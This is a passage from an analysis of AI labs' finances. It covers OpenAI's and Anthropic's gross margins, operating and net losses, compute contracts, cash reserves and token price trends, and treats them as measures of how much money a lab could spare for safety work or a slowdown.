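Another $0.2 billion for servers and networking equipment brought the total cost to $4.3 billion. That leaves a gross profit of $1.8 billion, a margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 25 to 45 percent. A typical software company has a gross margin of 60 to 80 percent.

The study was first published in January 2026. A March revision raised the estimate of inference costs after new information came in, and removed the cost of free users from marketing expenses, where the study's sources had apparently put it.

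The result is The Information's annual figure applied to a shorter period, with a small extra cost added, so it should not count as separate evidence for a margin near 30 percent. It also assumes that inference took the same share of revenue all year. If serving paying customers became steadily more profitable, as the compute margin suggests, the margin in the later months may have been above 30 percent, unless free use grew quickly enough to cancel the gain.

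One of the study's side calculations shows how much a single free product can cost. Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, were making almost seven million videos a day in November. Sevilla and colleagues estimate the cost at about $250 million, based on the price OpenAI charged developers for video and an assumed margin of 20 percent. They treat this as small compared with total inference costs, but it equals about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue for the period. OpenAI closed Sora in 2026.

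### Anthropic up to the end of 2025

Anthropic's gross margin started much lower, at negative 94 percent in 2024, according to The Information. That means the company spent $1.94 on delivering its product for every dollar it received. In December 2025, with the year nearly over, Anthropic projected a margin of 40 percent for 2025, 10 points below an earlier goal.

Epoch AI applied the 40 percent margin to expected revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies inference costs of $2.7 billion, and compared this with a reported $4.1 billion for training. It calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. The same dataset covers two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. After paying for inference, MiniMax had 28 percent of its revenue left in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had 67 percent left in the first half. Both were tiny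 by comparison, with revenues of $53 million and $27 million, but the difference between them suggests that the industry had no standard margin.

Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough check of the 40 percent margin. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, cites the prospectus for revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and compute and infrastructure costs of $4.381 billion in the first nine months. Tully reports that in the last quarter Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar of those costs. That implies costs of about $3 billion for the quarter and $7.4 billion for the year. Epoch AI's figures for inference and training add up to $6.8 billion. The margin was still 40 percent if the $0.6 billion difference was all training, but a little under 30 percent if it was all inference.

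### The 2026 prospectus and the 85 percent margin

The prospectus and its November amendment report compute and infrastructure as one expense, which covers training and research as well as inference. Anthropic divides revenue by this expense to get what it calls compute efficiency, which was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Sacra warns that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, but it can be used to calculate the share of revenue left after the whole expense. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter amount.

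| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | All compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | about 3.0 | about −45% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 42% |

Inference can't cost more than all computing combined, so if computing is the only cost deducted, the gross margin on serving models was at least 52 percent in the second quarter and at least 42 percent in the third. The third-quarter figures are unaudited.

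Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used data on computing to estimate the second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. That now looks too low, and could be right only if other direct costs, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, took at least another 8 percent of revenue. Brookhart, Huang and Patel were more optimistic in July. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026), they modeled the company using its products, price tiers and types of customer, and argued that Anthropic had better margins than OpenAI and could use them to extend its lead.

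Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from The Information, put a far higher number in its headline just after Anthropic published the prospectus. A short item on the Chinese financial site 中财网, *Anthropic算力变现加速 85%毛利率验证商业化拐点* (2026), had already given Anthropic a gross margin of 85 percent for the third quarter and, separately, a compute margin above 40 percent on October 18, eight days before the filing.

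The second of these matches the 42 percent in the table, so "compute margin" here means what is left after all computing costs. OpenAI uses the term for something quite different. The 85 percent must exclude most of Anthropic's computing costs, because an 85 percent margin on revenue of $17 billion allows for only $2.5 billion of direct costs, about 25 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. It most likely deducts the computing used to serve paying customers but not training and research. It may also exclude the computing used to serve free users. In that case, the closest equivalent at OpenAI is the 70 percent compute margin of October 2025, not the 43 percent in the accounts.

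Whether an 85 percent margin is plausible depends on how Anthropic divides its computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, about 40 percent of it went to inference in 2025. The same split in the third quarter of 2026 would give a margin of 77 percent, and an even split would give 71 percent. For the margin to reach 85 percent, the share spent on paying customers has to fall to about a quarter. That could happen if Anthropic was expanding its research faster than its sales, or if it counts some of the cost of serving customers elsewhere. Either way, paying customers appear to cover the cost of serving them several times over. The skeptics in Palazzolo's headline would be wrong if they think Anthropic sells its tokens below cost, but they could still be right that the business as a whole loses money.

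### What moves the margin

The cost of serving a model depends first on the hardware. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains why output costs more than input. A model reads all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, in one pass, but writes its output one token at a time. For each token it writes, the chips must fetch the entire model and the stored conversation from high-speed memory. Providers spread that cost by batching, or writing the next token for many customers at once, so that a single fetch of the model serves them all.

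Suppose a hypothetical server costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. Fetching the model takes 20 milliseconds, each conversation adds half a millisecond, and the lab sells output at $20 per million tokens.

| Conversations in a batch | Time per round | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 ms | $205 | −925% |
| 40 | 40 ms | $10 | 50% |
| 80 | 60 ms | $7.50 | 63% |

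Larger batches save money, but each customer waits longer for an answer, and the savings shrink as conversations take up more of the server's time. Better hardware also saves money. A server with twice the memory speed at the same rent would cut the cost at 40 conversations per batch to $5 and raise the margin to 75 percent.

Utilization, the share of time that the chips spend on useful work, matters just as much. If the server with 40 conversations is idle half the time, its cost per token doubles to $20 and the margin disappears. Labs can fill quiet hours by selling cheaper processing to customers who don't need an immediate reply, as Anthropic does. They can also give idle chips to researchers, and the reported margin then depends on how much of the chips' rent they count as a research expense.

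Anthropic told investors that short-term computing capacity costs significantly more than the same computing under multiyear contracts, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half its total for compute and infrastructure. The size of the premium isn't public. If long-term contracts could have supplied the same capacity for about a third less, computing would have taken 48 percent of revenue, as in the second quarter, instead of 58 percent. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. With that money and the same usage, computing would still have taken 56 percent of revenue, so lower prices were a small part of the decline in gross margin.

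Customer mix affects the margin because subscribers pay a fixed fee however many tokens they use. If a million tokens cost the lab $10 to serve, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses half a million leaves a margin of 75 percent, while one who uses three million costs $30 to serve, a loss of $10. Anthropic got 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage, which protects it from very heavy users. But its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue and are in a good position to ask for discounts.

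According to Bergen's story, OpenAI had the better compute margin on paid accounts in late 2025, while Anthropic got more out of its total spending on servers. The mix of paying and free users may also explain this difference, since OpenAI could have served its paying customers cheaply but had far more free users to support.

Sales through cloud companies further complicate the comparison. A Goldman Sachs team quoted by 赵 in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, explains that Anthropic counts all customer spending on Claude through its cloud partners as revenue and the partners' share as a cost. OpenAI reports revenue net of its partners' share. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's method inflates its revenue relative to companies that report net.

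The effect on the margin is less obvious. Suppose a customer spends 100 through a cloud company that keeps 25, and the lab pays 30 for inference.

| Treatment of the cloud company's 25 | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducted before revenue (net) | 75 | 30 | 60% |
| Direct cost (gross) | 100 | 55 | 45% |
| Marketing expense (gross) | 100 | 30 | 70% |

The lab has 45 left in every row, but gross booking can raise or lower the margin, depending on where the partner's share is recorded. If Anthropic's 85 percent margin was calculated after deducting that share as a direct cost, inference and partners would have taken only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. That seems very little for a company that sells through three large cloud platforms, so the partners' share is more likely recorded on another line.

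### Gross margin and slack

A high margin on paying customers rules out one explanation for a lack of restraint, which is that Anthropic loses money on every token and so can't fund safety work without new investment. The prospectus shows that this is no longer true. In the third quarter, about $7 billion remained after all computing costs, including those for training and research. That is a better starting point for estimating slack than the 85 percent margin, which leaves out the cost of developing the next model. Salaries, marketing and payments to partners still have to come out of the $7 billion.

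It may not last, though. The share left after computing rose by nearly 100 percentage points in two quarters and then fell by 10 in one. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's cloud commitments would put heavy pressure on margins if demand slowed. If revenue in the third quarter had been a fifth lower and the computing bill unchanged, the $7 billion would have shrunk to $3.7 billion. A lab could reasonably use one good quarter to pay for a longer round of testing, but using it to justify a permanent increase in the safety budget would be riskier.

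Investors also watch the gross margin. PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026 required a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, and that a fair value would be 70 to 81 percent lower if the margin were below 35 percent. This gives managers a reason to resist safeguards that make every answer more expensive to produce, even when the company could easily pay for them. They don't have the same reason to resist safety research, because its cost isn't counted in the gross margin.

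At OpenAI, the most obvious candidate for slack is the roughly $4 billion it spent on free users in 2025. It could have limited free use and put some of the money into safety without changing its gross margin as measured in the accounts. But free users are future subscribers and an audience for advertising. Each cost OpenAI about $5 in 2025, and the company projects advertising revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. If those projections are right, free use is an investment that OpenAI would be reluctant to cut.

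OpenAI's 43 percent margin amounted to $5.6 billion in 2025, less than a third of what it spent on research and development that year.

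## Company accounts: operating losses, training costs and compute commitments

OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it took in from customers. TechSpot lists the main costs from the leaked accounts, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
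| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| Other costs | −0.91 | −1.58 |
| Operating result | −8.78 | −20.92 |

OpenAI's operating loss more than doubled to $20.92 billion, although it fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue. More than half of the research spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power. The net loss was nearly $39 billion, mostly because of an accounting adjustment related to OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure. TechSpot puts the net loss without that adjustment at about $8 billion, but that figure can't describe the underlying business because it is far smaller than the operating loss.

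The invented lab could turn its loss into a profit by postponing some of its training, but OpenAI could not have done so in 2025. Even with no research spending, it would have lost $1.7 billion unless it had also cut marketing or free use. Slower research would have greatly reduced the money OpenAI needed from investors, but it would still have needed some.

### OpenAI in 2026 and its forecasts to 2030

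OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in 2026, and its losses grew too. The first-quarter figures below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and the others come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted operating loss ($ billion) | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | about 7.0 | $1.22 |
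| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Including that cost gives a loss of $13.5 billion, the *Financial Times* figure cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

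How long OpenAI can keep operating depends more on its cash than on its accounting losses. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80 percent above an earlier one, which must have been about $25 billion.

In a presentation prepared for investors in July, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of about $840 billion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026). Over the same period, it projected computing and infrastructure costs of about $856 billion and total free cash flow of minus $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the company had given investors a much lower computing figure in February,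 though its forecast for cash use had since improved.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which will run out in 2028 according to the presentation. The newer forecasts are consistent with this date, since spending a total of $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 would leave about $37 billion, less than another year's spending at the same rate. So for the rest of the decade, OpenAI will have to pay for any restraint with money from investors who hope for a tenfold rise in revenue.

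OpenAI had planned to list its shares in autumn 2026 but postponed the listing, citing growing public concern about the safety risks of fast AI progress. Some investors told reporters that managers also feared the stock market would not accept its large losses. Both explanations may be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each mattered.

### Anthropic's operating results

Anthropic has lost much less. Its operating loss was $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). By the figures given earlier, its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion and computing cost about $7.4 billion, a shortfall of about $2.8 billion before salaries and other costs. Those other costs were about $0.9 billion in the first half. If they were at least as high in the second half, Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was roughly $4.6 billion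 or more.

Revenue then rose above computing costs. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic brought in about 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it brought in more than two dollars.

| 2026 | Revenue per dollar of computing | All other operating costs ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin |
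|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $1.40 | 3.0 | −1.67 | −13% |
| Second quarter | $2.08 | 5.0 | +0.97 | 19% |
| Third quarter | $1.72 | 7.7 | −0.57 | 15% |

Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, even after paying for the research and training behind its next models. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company, which blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charge was non-cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

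Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes both the donations and pay in shares. On that basis, it earned about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This figure is a fair guide to how much cash the business produces, but it is less reliable as a guide to how much the company could spare, because a lab that stopped giving shares to its researchers would soon lose staff.

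### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record the notes at their current value, which rises with the value of the shares.

Suppose the invented lab borrows 10 through a note that converts into a tenth of the company, when the company is worth 100. If investors later value the company at 400, the note is worth 40, so the lab records a debt of 40 instead of 10 and reports a loss of 30. The other owners bear a cost, because the lender will receive shares worth 40 for a loan of 10. But the lab has paid nobody, so it has as much money for salaries, chips or safety research as it had before.

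The charge therefore grows when investors become more optimistic. Anthropic's quarterly net loss peaked at $66.3 billion in the second quarter, although the operating business made a profit that quarter, and fell to $23.3 billion in the third. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes one exception. Older, interest-free loans of $6.2 billion from Amazon remain unconverted because converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12 percent limit on ownership.

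Anthropic's cash increased during the half-year of the record loss, even without new investment. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion, and Tully subtracts capital spending of $482 million to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Adjusted operating profit accounts for only $1.62 billion of the cash from operations. The other $2.3 billion must have come from items such as interest, customers' advance payments and bills not yet due. Some of these only move cash from one period to another, so a lab shouldn't count on them to fund a permanent safety program.

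The low capital spending may not last either. Anthropic has mostly rented complete computing services, but it now plans to buy some of the chips for data centers that other companies operate. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost. Buying chips would reduce Anthropic's free cash flow.

### Whether a model repays its training

Altman and Amodei have both suggested that a lab can lose money every year while each of its models makes money. Suppose a model costs c to develop and earns k times c after running costs, while its successor costs g times c. The model's lifetime profit is

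(k − 1)c

If the lab develops the successor while selling the current model, the company's result for that period is

(k − g)c

A company can make a loss even when its current model earns more than it cost. This happens when k, the model's revenue divided by its cost, is between 1 and g, the successor's cost divided by the current model's cost. The hypothetical lab's model cost 15 and earns 40, so k is about 2.7. Its successor costs 45, so g is 3, and the company makes a loss.

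At OpenAI, k appears to have been below 1. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 probably did not earn back its development cost. In the four months before GPT-5 was replaced, OpenAI made a gross profit of about $1.8 billion on everything it sold. The leaked accounts support their conclusion. Research spending averaged $1.6 billion a month in 2025, so even before marketing and Microsoft's revenue share were deducted, that profit could have covered GPT-5's development only if it took little more than one month's research budget.

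The claim still fails if we allow more time between research and sales. If research in 2024 produced the products of 2025, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion to earn a gross profit of $5.57 billion, so k is about 0.7. The result for 2026 could be better. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025 and projected revenue of $36 billion for 2026, so it would need a gross margin of 53 percent to recover that spending, up from 43 percent in 2025. Even then, marketing costs would make the model generation unprofitable overall.

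Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026, by contrast, was $2.4 billion according to Kahn, which leaves a gross profit of $13.9 billion. He also reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research, but this can't be right, because all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in those months. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development expense, including salaries.

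On that reading, Anthropic had another $4.9 billion of costs, mainly for marketing, administration and payments to partners. Subtracting these from gross profit leaves $9 billion to cover the development of the models on sale. Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on computing in all of 2025, including some for serving customers. Researchers' pay would add to the development cost, but Anthropic's models seem to have earned back most or all of that cost within six months, with more sales to come.

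Growth explains much of the contrast. Anthropic developed these models when it was a far smaller company, and its quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A model that cost the same to develop would have earned much less in a market that wasn't growing. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent while computing costs grew by 77 percent. If that continued, Anthropic would be in the position its chief executive described, where each model is profitable but the company as a whole loses money. If growth slowed further, the models might become unprofitable too.

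The two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, run the same kind of business with few customers. In their listing documents, MiniMax reported research spending of about $180 million for the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai reported about 1.6 billion yuan ($220 million) for the first half.

| Company and period | Left after serving customers | Research and development | Share of research covered |
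|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $15 million | $180 million | 8% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $18 million | $220 million | 8% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $5.6 billion | $19.2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $13.9 billion | $9.7 billion | 143% |

The companies divide their costs differently, but the differences in the last column are large enough to be meaningful. Z.ai kept a far higher share of its revenue than MiniMax after paying for inference, but covered no more of its research costs. Scale matters more than gross margin here because a lab develops a model once and can sell it to any number of customers. A small lab that wants to stay near the frontier has almost no earnings to spend on restraint.

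Companies also have little time to recover the cost of a model. Lorica notes that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months, and concludes that the company cannot easily slow development. The figure suggests that customers like new models, but it overstates what a delay would cost, because Anthropic would lose all of that revenue only if all of those customers left. Many of them had switched from an older Claude model. If the newer one had come out three months later, some would have gone to a rival and others would have kept paying for the old one.

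### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth far more than its revenue. Published totals vary widely, mainly because the October prospectus left the total blank and readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counted $630 billion from seven service agreements and equipment leases. Lorica and Mowshowitz both got about $800 billion.

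Anthropic supplied its own figure in November. Rijo gives $895.4 billion from the first amendment to the prospectus, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $900.9 billion from the second. The figure covers purchases and leases of all kinds, including contracts signed after the end of September. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

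The terms of the cloud contracts matter as much as their total value. Zinner sets out the largest contracts, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated amount for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
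| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three their minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so late data centers would delay the bills.

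About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is under agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing funding and a site. The remaining $682 billion, or 76 percent, looks firm. Tully's count of seven contracts gives a similar share, 70 percent. The firm share may be lower than either figure. The terminable or conditional agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the year to September 2027, but SpaceXAI alone expects about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered everything, so the $213.8 billion probably excludes its contract. If the $895.4 billion includes that contract at full value, Anthropic could avoid paying tens of billions of dollars more.

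Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract would make a slowdown easier to afford, because the company could give notice if it stopped training for several months and save over $9 billion a quarter. Under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it would still have to pay the minimum and either leave chips idle or find another use for them, such as serving existing models more cheaply or running safety experiments. A lab that has already slowed training gives up little by assigning some of its prepaid chips to safety research.

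### Reserves against commitments

Anthropic now has a great deal of cash to put toward these promises. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News. Nearly all of it should go to the company, because existing holders planned to sell only 24 million of the 825 million shares listed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's latest accounts are still the unaudited ones for the third quarter.

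At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The proceeds of the listing raise this to about $228 billion. Under its contracts, the company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $228 billion would cover the first year's payments about three times, but only about half of the total due by the end of 2030.

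How much of this money is slack depends on future sales. Suppose revenue stays at the third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and cash costs other than computing stay at $18 billion. Anthropic would have $50 billion a year for computing, or about $211 billion by the end of 2030. Its contracts would cost $241 billion more than that, slightly more than all of its reserves. If revenue fell by a third and other costs did not, the money would run out in late 2029. (Both cases assume that Anthropic needs no computing beyond its existing contracts and gets out of none of them.)

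Anthropic can survive a delay of a few months. If holding back a model for half a year cost it a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, and it saved nothing on computing, it would lose about $6.8 billion, or 3 percent of its reserves. But a permanent end to growth would use up all of the reserves by the end of 2030. After September 2027 its computing contracts cost an average of $117 billion a year, well above current revenue, so the company has in effect committed itself to growing.

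Amodei has said that the company plans for this danger. At a conference in December 2025, he said that a lab must order computing years before it knows its revenue, and that a lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors. He said Anthropic bases its plans on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. If the forecast behind that percentile is sound, the company should usually have money to spare. But Anthropic has kept signing contracts as its revenue has grown, and these commit the spare money to new obligations.

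OpenAI has less room to absorb a delay. It plans to spend $856 billion on computing to 2030, though it could probably still cancel some of that, and it already uses about $11 billion of cash a quarter. Losing a fifth of its revenue for six months, at the third-quarter rate, would cost $4 billion, about one month's cash use. OpenAI could afford that loss by itself, but the greater risk is that investors would see the delay as a sign of weakness while the company was trying to raise more money.

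### The share that suppliers take

Much of the money customers pay for AI models goes to the companies that supply computing power. In 2025, Microsoft received $6.1 billion of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or about 81 percent, and another $10.59 billion from OpenAI's research budget. The total of $16.7 billion was $1.28 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue. Through 2030, OpenAI plans to spend slightly more on computing and infrastructure than all of its projected revenue.

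Anthropic's suppliers take a smaller and less steady share of its revenue. Computing and infrastructure costs were about twice revenue in the first half of 2025, 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 58 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud companies also earn a fee on sales through their marketplaces, and those sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

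Cloud companies use part of these payments to buy chips, put up buildings and pay for electricity, and some may earn only a normal return. Chip makers do much better. Nvidia, the largest of them, reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for its financial year to January 2025, so a good part of what a lab pays for rented chips ends up as Nvidia's gross profit. Paying 20 percent less for computing in the third quarter of 2026 would have saved Anthropic $2 billion and turned its operating loss into a profit of $1.4 billion.

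Computing prices may be starting to fall. The Information reported in early December that some Nvidia servers were going unsold and rental rates were dropping. Lower rates would help Anthropic replace the short-term capacity that hurt its third-quarter result. They would help less with its long contracts, because Anthropic owes minimum payments on those regardless of use. A rival that had waited to sign could then have lower costs.

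Some suppliers invest part of the money back in the labs, usually with conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement from March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google can defer part of its offer if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Anthropic has met such targets so far, but a lab that gave up sales for safety could find this money harder to get when it needed it.

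## Price records: how token prices have moved since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI can grow their revenue to cover their computing contracts only if customers keep paying enough for tokens. Reports about token prices often seem to contradict each other because they track different things. The price of a fixed level of ability, meaning what a buyer must pay for a model at least as good as, say, GPT-4, has fallen by more than 99 percent since 2023. The list price of the best model on sale has fallen by a little over half, though it rose for much of 2026. The cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses, has risen for the best models.

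### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI builds its price index by choosing a test and a score, such as the 33 percent that GPT-4 got on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then finds the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as well. Input and output tokens have different prices, so the index has to combine them. Epoch AI's figures match a mix of three input tokens to one output token. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which gives

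(3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = 37.5

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Finally, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of these prices. Its slope gives an average decline of 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

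How fast prices have fallen depends heavily on the test used to measure performance. By Epoch AI's fitted prices, the price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell about 16-fold a year, while the price of matching its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, fell more than 70-fold a year. Small models caught up with GPT-4 on some tests long before others. Claude 3 Haiku equaled it on the science questions in March 2024 but scored only 71 on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86. A buyer who needed GPT-4's general knowledge could not have switched to Haiku, so an index based on one test can exaggerate the savings.

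The starting date matters even more. The price series for a score of 50 percent on GPQA Diamond starts with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and the series for 53 percent starts with GPT-4o in May 2024. Both end with Phi 4 in December 2024. The price of reaching 50 percent fell about 47-fold a year, while the price of reaching 53 percent fell roughly 900-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's published range. The 900-fold rate is annualized from four models released over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, and nobody has observed a fall that large over a full year. The bottom of the range, 9-fold a year, is for matching GPT-3.5's score on a programming test.

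More recent estimates are closer together. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that prices fell 13-fold over the year to September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an estimate of about 10-fold a year from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) advertises a small model, Luna, that matches the best models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall. Rates on single tests still vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2-fold on problems from a math competition.

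If prices fall 13-fold a year, an ability that sells for $10 today will sell for about $2.80 in six months. A lab that holds a model back for those six months will have to sell it at the lower price if rivals catch up in the meantime.

### The list price of the best model

The best model on sale keeps changing, so its list price over time shows what labs charge for frontier models, not how the price of any one product changes. Deciding which model was best at each date is partly a matter of judgment.

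| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
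| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

At a ratio of three input tokens to one output token, the price of a top model fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $16 in November 2026. This 57 percent fall works out to about 1.3-fold a year, far slower than the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. The price had already dropped to $7.50 by May 2024, with GPT-4o, and the newest top models cost about twice that.

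Labs usually raise the top price by adding a more expensive model above the existing ones. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *LLM API Pricing 2026*, and The Decoder notes that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best widely available model. But Anthropic, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, described Fable 5's price as less than half that of Mythos Preview, which it had offered only to selected organizations.

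### The cost of a finished task

Customers ultimately pay for finished work. PitchBook calculates its cost as

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed, and each attempt uses tokens. An 80 percent cut in the token price lowers the customer's bill only if token use grows less than fivefold. If token use grows tenfold, the customer pays twice as much as before.

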